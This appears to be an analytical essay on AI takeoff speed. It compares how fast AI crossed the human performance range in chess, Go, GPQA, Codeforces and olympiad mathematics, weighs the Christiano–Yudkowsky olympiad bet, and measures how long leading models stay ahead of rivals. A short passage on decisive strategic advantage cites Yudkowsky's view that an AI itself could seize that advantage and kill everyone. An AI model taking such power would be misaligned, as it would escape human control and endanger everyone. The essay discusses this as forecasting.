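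**Crossing time = date AI first beats the specialists' average − date AI first beats competent non-specialists**

A full crossing ends later, when AI beats the best specialists. Hardly any benchmark has all three human scores.

### Decades in board games

AI Impacts has timed how long AI took to cross the human range in several older cases, usually starting from beginner level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) begins in 1957, with a program rated around 800. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but no program's rating passed the highest human one until Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 in 2006. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) found that the crossing took more than 30 years.

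| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the world champion | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft (video game) | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

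Some of these dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses 1994 as the end date because the program Chinook drew six games with the champion before illness forced him to withdraw, but Chinook never beat him. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) notes that the AI compares less well with people when it is limited to human command speed. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson) estimates that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it at detecting this eye disease, but the dates it gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

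How long a crossing appears to take can depend heavily on the skill level chosen as its start. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children with a large handicap to beating everyone, but only six months to go from first beating a professional to beating a champion. AlphaGo's jump came within those six months, so a long crossing can still include a sudden improvement.

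### How wide the human range is

A crossing can be short because AI is improving quickly or because there is little distance to cover:

**Crossing time = width of the human range ÷ rate of progress**

Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow, with the "village idiot" and Einstein close together on a scale that includes other animals. *The road from human level to superintelligent AI* similarly argues that if human intelligence is a small part of what is possible, AI should pass through the human range quickly. In chess and Go, AI took only years to go from matching the best players to being far stronger.

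AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The similarity of human brains doesn't necessarily mean that a small improvement in design separates a poor performer from a great one, because breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse even if the machine was hard to build.

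Chess provides a rough check on progress beyond the human range. Programs improved at nearly the same pace after leaving that range as they had while crossing it, gaining about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and 47 a year from then to 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558. AI Impacts cautions that its best data come from board games, and that AI which improves itself could progress much faster.

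### GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. PhD-level experts answered questions in their own field, while skilled non-experts answered with unrestricted web access. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the experts' score as 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes the experts themselves identified. The non-experts scored 34%.

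Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to the testing company Vals AI, these are questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one in three non-experts did. Non-experts therefore averaged at most 33% on Diamond, little better than guessing. The selection also raises the experts' average, which LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, puts at 81.3%, compared with 65% on the full test. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* compares models' Diamond scores with the 65% figure, which makes AI look better than it should.

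OpenAI recruited its own PhD experts to answer the Diamond questions in 2024, and reports at the time gave their average score as 69.7%. The table shows the first model known to have passed each score, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Human score | First model above it | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, full test: 34% | GPT-4, 39% | 0 |
| Experts, full test: 65% | o1-preview, 73.3% (September 2024) | 18 |
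| OpenAI's experts, Diamond: 69.7% | o1-preview, 73.3% (September 2024) | 18 |
| Experts without their admitted mistakes, full test: 74% | o1, 77.3% (September 2024) | 18 |
| Experts, Diamond: 81.3% | o3, 87.7% (December 2024) | 21 |
| Best specialists | No published human score | – |

Models therefore took 18 to 21 months to get from the non-experts' score to the experts' average, or longer if a model before GPT-4 could already have beaten the non-experts. Counting from GPQA's publication in late 2023 gives only 10 to 13 months, but GPT-4 was already above the non-experts' score by then, so that figure partly reflects when the test came out.

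The overall score hides large differences between subjects. These are OpenAI's Diamond results with one attempt per question:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |

If the experts had scored 69.7% in every subject, o1 would have outscored them only in physics. Their real scores probably differed by subject, so o1 may have outscored the chemists or biologists too. In physics, OpenAI's models went from below the experts' overall average to far above it in the four months between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

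This crossing contained a step, at least among OpenAI's models. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the overall score rose from 39% to 50.6%, or about 9.9 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 53.9% by September 2024:

**(73.3 − 53.9) ÷ 9.9 = 2.0 years ahead of trend**

The result is almost the same in log-odds. But the 39% may come from a different set of GPQA questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in between, so o1-preview's lead over the whole frontier was probably smaller.

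### Other tests with human scores

| Test | Human score | AI scores | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Ratings of all competitors | 11th percentile in May 2024; 89th in September 2024 | 4 months for the middle of the range |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 62% of 13,405 attempts | Under 5% in March 2025; about 54% in December 2025 | Over 9 months to the average attempt |
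| GAIA (questions for AI assistants) | 92% | 15% in 2023 | No end date |
| Published diagnostic cases | 20% (21 physicians) | 80–85.5% in 2025 | No start date |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | Experts = 1 | 0.61 before 2025; 1.13 by the end of 2025 | No start date |

Codeforces is the clearest case of a fast crossing, and it has the best human baseline because large numbers of people compete under similar rules. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile in March 2023. Eighteen months later, o1 reached the 89th percentile, with most of the rise in the last four months. Between GPT-4 and o3, model ratings rose by about 1,300 points a year, about thirty times as fast as chess programs had improved. Ratings from different games are only loosely comparable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to differences between the rating scales.

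No profession specialises in ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, so its human score belongs near the bottom of the range. Margondai and colleagues describe commercial AI systems as far below the human baseline at the end of 2025. That is true if the baseline is 100%, since essentially every puzzle had at least one human solver, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored only about eight points below the average human attempt.

The table leaves out tests whose human score is an assumption. For TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where agents do office work, Margondai and colleagues set the human score at 100% because the tasks were meant to be routine. That may be close to the truth, but a single assumed score doesn't provide a range of human scores for models to cross.

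Humanity's Last Exam is even harder to compare with human performance, because it has no measured human average. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) as a test at the frontier of human knowledge, built because models had passed 90% on older exams. A chemist might answer a few of the chemistry questions among its 2,500 public questions and almost nothing else. A score of 50% would show that AI knows more across these subjects than any one person, but not whether it had passed the specialists in any of them.

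### What distorts a crossing time

Small human samples can shift the estimated crossing dates by years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) based the start of the human range on five people, who labeled photographs for as long as they had patience, and the top on one trained person. The five got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, which AlexNet passed in 2012 with 84.7%. If the paper had used the best of the five instead of the median, the crossing would have started in 2013 or later and taken at most two years.

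Testing a new sample of people can change whether models score above or below humans. According to *Progress in artificial intelligence*, people scored 91% on the ConceptARC puzzles in 2023, well above GPT-4. Research in 2025 found that 73% of the answer grids people produced were correct, while that year's models scored above 77%.

The physicians who scored 20% on diagnostic cases were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search for information or ask colleagues. The cases were unusually difficult ones that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had picked. The result is weak evidence of when AI passed the specialists a hospital would consult.

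Contamination, in which a model has seen test material during training, makes the model appear to finish crossing the human expert range earlier than it really does. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models can often name the faulty file in a SWE-bench problem from the problem's description alone. Models do this much more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they remember the benchmark's projects.

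Wrong answer keys lower the scores of both people and models. They affect about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid. A model that got every valid question right and guessed on the others would then average 94%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' own test, so either fewer questions are invalid, or Astra guessed luckily, or it had learned some of the wrong answers in the key.

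The choice of tests also hides many of the dates when models first passed non-specialists. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one model family had scored above 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. New tests are designed to be hard for current models, which may already have passed non-specialists by the time the tests appear. There is a similar gap in the record for older programs. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to measure how long AI took to pass average people and then experts, but changed its approach partly because some programs had only been tested against experts.

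### Passing a test and doing a job

OpenAI cautioned that o1's GPQA result did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects". On GPQA, experts answer short questions that someone else has already made precise, but much of their usual work is deciding what to ask and noticing when an answer is wrong.

Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports that the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on RE-Bench with two hours for each problem. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Whether AI had passed the experts on this benchmark therefore depended on the time limit. Agents have improved since then.

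Other tests closer to ordinary work showed a similar lag. Around the time models passed the GPQA experts, the best agents completed roughly 30% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce finished pieces of work from 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compare them blind with human work. They rated the best 2025 model as good as or better than the human on just under half the tasks. That puts the model close to the human expert level on individual tasks, though the graders often disagreed with one another.

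Margondai and colleagues conclude that, on well-defined tasks with answers people can check, AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. This estimate is likely too short as an average for all tasks because it includes only completed crossings. For example, if AI crosses the expert range in two years on two tests but is still within it on three others, counting only the first two gives an average of two years, even if the other three take longer.

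### How short a crossing would refute "slowly"

Christiano never defined "slowly" exactly, but he estimated that AI would take about a year to double its impact, so a year is a reasonable minimum. His prediction would be wrong if AI went from competent non-specialist to best specialist in less than a year on many tasks, because it would have passed the experts before its impact had doubled once.

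GPQA stays within this limit, since AI reached only the experts' average in 18 to 21 months. Codeforces comes closer to breaking it, but the climb from the bottom of the rankings to the 89th percentile took a year and a half, and the best human competitors were still ahead. Two tests are also far from "many tasks". Both crossings were still much faster than those in chess and Go, though the chess and Go times are longer partly because they are measured from beginner level.

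Models can cross the human expert range quickly without a discontinuous jump. Going from the non-specialists' 34% on GPQA to the experts' 65% is a rise of 1.28 in log-odds, which takes 18 months at a steady 0.85 a year and three months at a steady 5.1 a year. A three-month crossing would refute "slowly" but would not contradict Christiano's belief in continuous progress. It would also give people very little warning. If developers released a leading model every six months, one model could be worse than the non-specialists and the next better than the experts.

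The actual crossings included a jump at o1, which is better evidence for Yudkowsky than how long they took. Christiano's prediction holds up better for whole jobs than for exams. Jobs are the fairer test because he was forecasting how useful AI would become.

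## Olympiad mathematics from AlphaGeometry to the 2025 gold medal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was one of Christiano's examples of AI moving slowly through the human range, and the subject of the one near-term bet he and Yudkowsky could agree on. Its problems are new every year, so they can't be in the training data of a model trained before the contest.

### How the contest works

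The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six students who have not yet started university. They get six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). They work on three in each of two 4.5-hour sessions and must prove their answers. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

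About half the contestants win a medal, and about 8% win gold. The score needed for gold therefore rises when the problems are easy. It was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. A typical contest has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. Someone who solves the four easier problems and scores no points on the other two gets 28, which was one point short of gold in 2024 and 2026.

### AlphaGeometry

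Many geometry proofs depend on a construction, a point or line added to the original diagram. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues presented in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), combines two programs to find such proofs. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to deduce every fact it can from the diagram. If those facts don't include the statement to be proved, a language model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again.

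Few geometry proofs exist in a form that computers can read, so the researchers made their own. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them and extracted 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9% used a construction, and the language model learned from those proofs which constructions help.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from olympiads since 2000. The best earlier program solved 10, and GPT-4 solved none when it wrote the proofs by itself. That looks like a large jump, but Trinh and colleagues also tested the parts separately:

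| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Older deduction rules | 7 |
| With new algebraic rules | 14 |
| With new algebraic rules and hand-written advice on constructions | 18 |
| With new algebraic rules and the language model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

A better engine with hand-written advice would have beaten the old record by 8 problems without the language model, which added 7 more. The test was also much narrower than the olympiad. It covered only geometry, and it left out a quarter of the eligible problems because the system's formal language could not express them.

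### AlphaProof and the 2024 silver score

Six months later, Google DeepMind tried a whole contest. It used AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of the earlier system, for geometry and a new system, AlphaProof, for the other subjects. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports the result.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it works:

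1. A language model translates about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations are inaccurate, but even these give AlphaProof something to prove or disprove.
2. A neural network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how much work remains.
3. A search program follows the most promising steps, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.
4. Each completed proof or disproof becomes training material for the network.
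5. On a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on those until it can solve the original.

This is close to AlphaZero's method, with Lean in place of the rules of Go.

At the 2024 contest, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model guessed hundreds of answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, taking two to three days on each. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds. Neither system solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both of which were combinatorics problems.

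Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, graded the proofs. They gave all four full marks, totaling 28 points. One point for partial progress on either of the other two problems would have raised the score to the gold threshold, but the systems took far longer than contestants are allowed.

Combinatorics was a general weakness. With the most computing power, AlphaProof solved 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

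### The 2025 gold scores

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, the gold threshold. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 but not Problem 6. They read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, without Lean or human translators.

OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model and attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Google used a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google also trained it on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems.

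The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. Former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out. Google's result is official, but the IMO checked only the proofs, not the model or how Google ran it, so outsiders have to rely on both companies' accounts of the conditions.

Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that the best model scored just under 40%, or about 17 points. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that this model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved Problem 3 in the best of four attempts and came fairly close on Problems 4 and 5. No public model solved Problem 1, the easiest for people. Each attempt already used a lot of extra computation, because the model wrote 32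 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament.

Better software may have been enough to close much of this gap. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) credits Huang and Yang with reaching gold level in 2025 by having public models check and revise their own proofs. Shortly after the contest, Epoch AI discussed a claim of this kind, which nobody had independently verified at the time.

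### Full marks in 2026

A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. The IMO organisers graded the solutions.

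The investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. However, Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents graded those solutions. AI graders can give scores that are too high. NVIDIA's Nemotron system scored 30 in the official contest, but Moshkov and colleagues found that their AI graders would have given it about 32, because those graders credited proofs on Problems 3 and 6 for which the official graders gave only one point each.

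Models differed more in other tests. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest, while the weaker models failed on Problem 3 in all 18 runs. Changing the software around one of them, GLM 5.2, raised its score from 20.7 to 32.0. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a system built mainly on GPT-5.6 proved formal versions of all six problems.

| Year | System | Score | Gold threshold | Graders |
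|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Best public model | just under 17 | 35 | *MathArena* |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | Former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Nemotron | 30 | 29 | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia; Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers |

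The best AI went from a high silver score to full marks in two years. Before 2024, according to Hubert and colleagues, even the best systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest olympiad problems. This barely fits Christiano's expectation that such progress would take years.

### The bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky first gave their olympiad forecasts in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms of their bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under the normal time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

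They based the question on an existing challenge, which required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought a rule like that could disqualify a system that was good enough, so he forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Neither company had released its gold-medal system before the 2025 contest, so neither system would have met the challenge's release requirement.

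The 2024 result didn't settle the bet, because the score was below gold and most of the solutions had taken days. A prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45% before the 2025 results and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a comment under the text of the bet, the market later resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

Christiano's forecast was not unusually low. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave a similar outcome about the same probability as he did, and superforecasters gave it a lower one, though one commenter on the bet thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, and another put the chance at 30%. The gold medal therefore counts against a view of how hard olympiad mathematics was for AI that many people held without sharing Christiano's view of takeoff.

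### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Christiano and Yudkowsky measured the stakes in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that one forecaster is more reliable than the other. If their probabilities are exactly 8% and 16%, the possible updates are:

**Gold: log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky**

**No gold: log₂(92 ÷ 84) = 0.13 bits, about an eighth of a bit, for Christiano**

A reader who began with equal confidence in each man's model would now give Yudkowsky's a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the same reader would have given Christiano's only 52%. Both men thought gold was unlikely, so its absence would have been only weak evidence for Christiano's model. He would have needed about eight wins at the same probabilities to offset one loss.

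Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability before the bet closed. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have earned two bits for a gold medal but lost 0.44 without one. Yudkowsky didn't change his forecast, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

Even one bit of evidence, which would double the odds, may be too much to take from the bet. A commenter argued that readers should shift their odds by a factor of only about 1.05, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano basically agreed. He had first written that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight if an AI won, but he moved this to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much. The bet compared forecasts based on a few hours of thought about olympiad problems, so it is a poor test of the two theories of takeoff.

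### What Christiano said he would infer

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He thought it would also suggest that the future was harder to predict than he had believed and that his ranges were too narrow.

The most relevant change concerned takeoff. He said he might go from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50%, because a win would suggest that takeoff depends on "sociological facts and engineering effort" more than on steady scaling. In odds, that is a move from 3:7 to 1:1, so he was treating gold as 7 ÷ 3 = 2.3 times as likely in a world headed for a hard takeoff. With gold at 8%, consistency would have required only a small move in the other direction if nobody won:

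**(30% − 8% × 50%) ÷ 92% = 28%**

He also listed what he would not infer from a win. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a win would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. It would also be little evidence about extending trends, because theorem proving had almost none, or about investment in economically important fields, because theorem proving was not one. He and Yudkowsky were both hopeful about similar methods, so a win would not be much evidence about the nature of intelligence either.

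These exclusions cover most of what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. Yudkowsky won the bet, but by the terms Christiano set beforehand, the result is little evidence against the claim that giant jumps are rare in areas where many people are working.

The 2025 systems do not fit neatly into either list. AlphaProof is the better example of focused engineering producing a sudden result in a neglected field, but it reached only silver, and Christiano had said that silver would not change his views. The systems that reached gold-medal scores came from work on general reasoning models, where several of the richest companies were competing. Christiano's excuse about low investment therefore applies less to them, and so does his reason for thinking a hard takeoff more likely.

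### The hardest problem

Christiano was more confident about a second prediction, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests under the same conditions. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined the hardest problem as Problem 6, except that it would be Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra.

| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | The rule's choice | Did an AI solve it? |
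|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |

No AI came close to a medal in 2022 or 2023, so this prediction held for all four years. Yudkowsky never gave a probability, so Christiano gained nothing for being right. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained log₂(96 ÷ 92) = 0.06 bits.

The exception for algebra decided which problem counted in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, the hardest for people that year, so without the exception the prediction would have held only because of the time limit. The exception was reasonable because Christiano thought the hardest and most irregular problems would take machines the longest to solve, whereas many algebra and geometry problems can be solved by long mechanical calculation. AlphaProof's failures in combinatorics fit that view.

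One commenter closely predicted the pattern of the 2025 results. He had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar contest, and argued that an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. In a year like 2015, he wrote, a specialised AI might score 35 and still be nowhere near solving a combinatorics Problem 6. In 2025 both systems scored 35 and missed only Problem 6, a combinatorics problem, although they were not specialised in the way he had imagined.

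Christiano had also said that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, and both conditions held. If "more limited" means half as much evidence in bits, his probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to about 40% instead of 50%. The two perfect scores in 2026 would have satisfied any version of the rule, but they came one year too late.

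### From silver to gold

The best scores from 2024 to 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, a rise of seven points, or one full problem, each year. Three scores from different exams are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a jump in 2025.

The AI systems that earned gold-medal scores in 2025 did not solve a harder problem than AI had solved before. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is brutal. He rated the five problems they solved between 5 and 25, and Problem 6, which they did not solve, at 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from a US contest in May 2025.

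Epoch AI concludes that the contest was a poor test of new abilities because it had almost no problems between medium and extreme difficulty. Five of its problems were rated 25 or lower, which has happened in only one other contest since 2000. A system that could solve a problem rated 40 would probably have got the same score as one that could solve only problems rated 25 or lower.

Gold was still hard to win on an easy exam because the threshold was higher. A system that did not solve Problem 6 needed every point on the other five. If it solves each of those independently with the same probability, its chance of solving all five is 8% at 60% per problem, 33% at 80%, and 77% at 95%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn an occasional gold medal into a likely one. Epoch AI thinks reliability was the real achievement, since each system submitted one solution per problem and none of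 the five solutions had a logical gap.

Nemotron's result shows that the difference between a silver and a gold medal can be small. It solved four problems in 2026, as Google's systems had in 2024, and scored one point on each of the other two. That gave it 30 points and a gold medal, two points more than Google's silver-medal score.

The larger jump came in 2024. The best results on miniF2F, a set of school-competition problems in formal languages, ranged from 37% to 43% before that year's olympiad. AlphaProof scored 96% with two minutes of computation per problem on a single chip. The comparison is rough because DeepMind used a corrected version of the test and may have tested a later AlphaProof than the one used on the olympiad problems. Even so, the jump resembles AlphaGo's, and Christiano's rule allows for both jumps because few others were working on either problem.

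### A new method behind the same curve

The scores of 28 in 2024 and 35 in 2025 came from different kinds of system. In 2024, people translated the problems, Lean checked the proofs, and the hardest problems took days. In 2025, a language model did all the work itself in 4.5 hours, and no program checked its reasoning. In 2026, Nemotron produced its four complete proofs within 76 minutes of the start of each session, but it used a very large number of chips.

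General language models had been far behind the specialised systems. GPT-4, for example, scored zero on AlphaGeometry's test. In March 2025, according to Epoch AI, no model did well at first on the US olympiad, which is about as difficult as the IMO. Deep Think solved one of the US olympiad's harder problems in May, and two general systems reached gold at the IMO in July. Language models therefore went from poor results to gold in four months, while the best score by any AI rose by only one problem in a year.

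Epoch AI doesn't think those four months contained a breakthrough. After the March contest, it judged that existing models already had much of what they needed, and it thinks the later results realised that potential. The evidence for this is fairly good. Two companies solved the same five problems in the same month, and a third, Harmonic, solved them with formal proofs. Several teams would be unlikely to reach gold at about the same time if it had depended on one rare insight.

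However, the older systems' scores obscured how quickly the newer systems were improving. Without AlphaProof, the rise in the best olympiad score in 2025 would have looked much more like a jump. The record was smooth partly because a specialised method happened to be near the gold threshold when a general one caught up. Google DeepMind had tested an early natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising, but it published no score, so outsiders could not have known how close the new method was.

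## How long leaders stayed ahead, and what that says about decisive advantage

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad in the same month. Many people who expect a jump fear that one project will instead get so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to dominate the world.

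### Why a jump could leave one project in charge

Bostrom argued that the outcome depends largely on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other has begun. If it lasts decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time.

Suppose the leader starts its takeoff four months before its closest rival. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes three months before the rival starts. If it lasts five years, the two takeoffs overlap for four years and eight months.

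"Takeoff speeds" describes the fast view as one in which whoever builds the first general AI has a decisive strategic advantage, and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky said this wasn't his view. He expected growth to stay around 5% until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so the decisive advantage would belong to the AI rather than its developers.

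On the continuous view, the leading system is only modestly better than the one before it, so a rival that can match the previous system is only modestly behind. Christiano's rule about crowded fields also suggests small leads, because if progress comes from many small improvements by many teams, no single team is likely to have all the important ones.

Yudkowsky accepted that the decisive system would have a close predecessor, but thought the predecessor might be only hours older. He pointed out that one hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that was almost critical. Such a smooth transition would not help a rival who was several months behind.

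The *lead time* of a model is the interval until a second developer matches its score on the same measure.

### Seventeen leaders since GPT-4

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days.

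The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is partly right to treat this as a sign of much fiercer competition, but many of the new leading models replaced one from the same company. In a later edition of Epoch AI's index, only 9 of the 17 lead changes were between companies. OpenAI held first place for 668 of the 831 days (80%) between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, including three unbroken runs of six to seven months.

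Lead times are therefore longer than stays at the top. The table lists some lead times, calculated from the scores and release dates in that later edition.

| Model | Released | Score | First match by another developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | o1-mini | 84 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
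| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

Across all 16 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median lead time is 90 days, nearly twice the median stay at the top.

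Small score differences can change individual lead times substantially. xAI released Grok 4 only 84 days after o3, and it scored 0.15 points lower in this edition. In the edition Epoch AI used to count the leaders, the two models tie, which would cut o3's lead time from 216 days to 84. GPT-4's lead would be longer if small margins didn't count. Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, and no rival beat it by a clear margin until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15 months after GPT-4's release.

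### How quickly others followed o1

In these years, o1 was the best opportunity for a new method to give one company a lasting lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 was *open-weight*, meaning anyone could download and run it.

On the index, R1 scored 139.7, well above o1-preview's 135.8 but three points below the full o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate test, WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it "did not actually catch up". Many people thought at the time that R1 had caught up with OpenAI completely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis from that month as showing that R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

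Google matched the full o1 at the end of March 2025. The first Chinese model to match it was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July, 220 days after o1's release. DeepSeek did not match it until September.

OpenAI's new method kept it ahead for three to five months, depending on which version of o1 one counts from. GPT-4's lead lasted much longer, even though GPT-4 came from scaling up a method that everyone already knew.

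### How far behind open models are

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models shows how long an ability takes to become available to almost anyone. Epoch AI estimated this lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at an average of four months for January to late May 2026.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the index from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher raises the lag to six months. The longer figure fits the size of the gap better, because open models were 8 points behind on average and the frontier, at 15 points a year, takes 6.4 months to rise that far.

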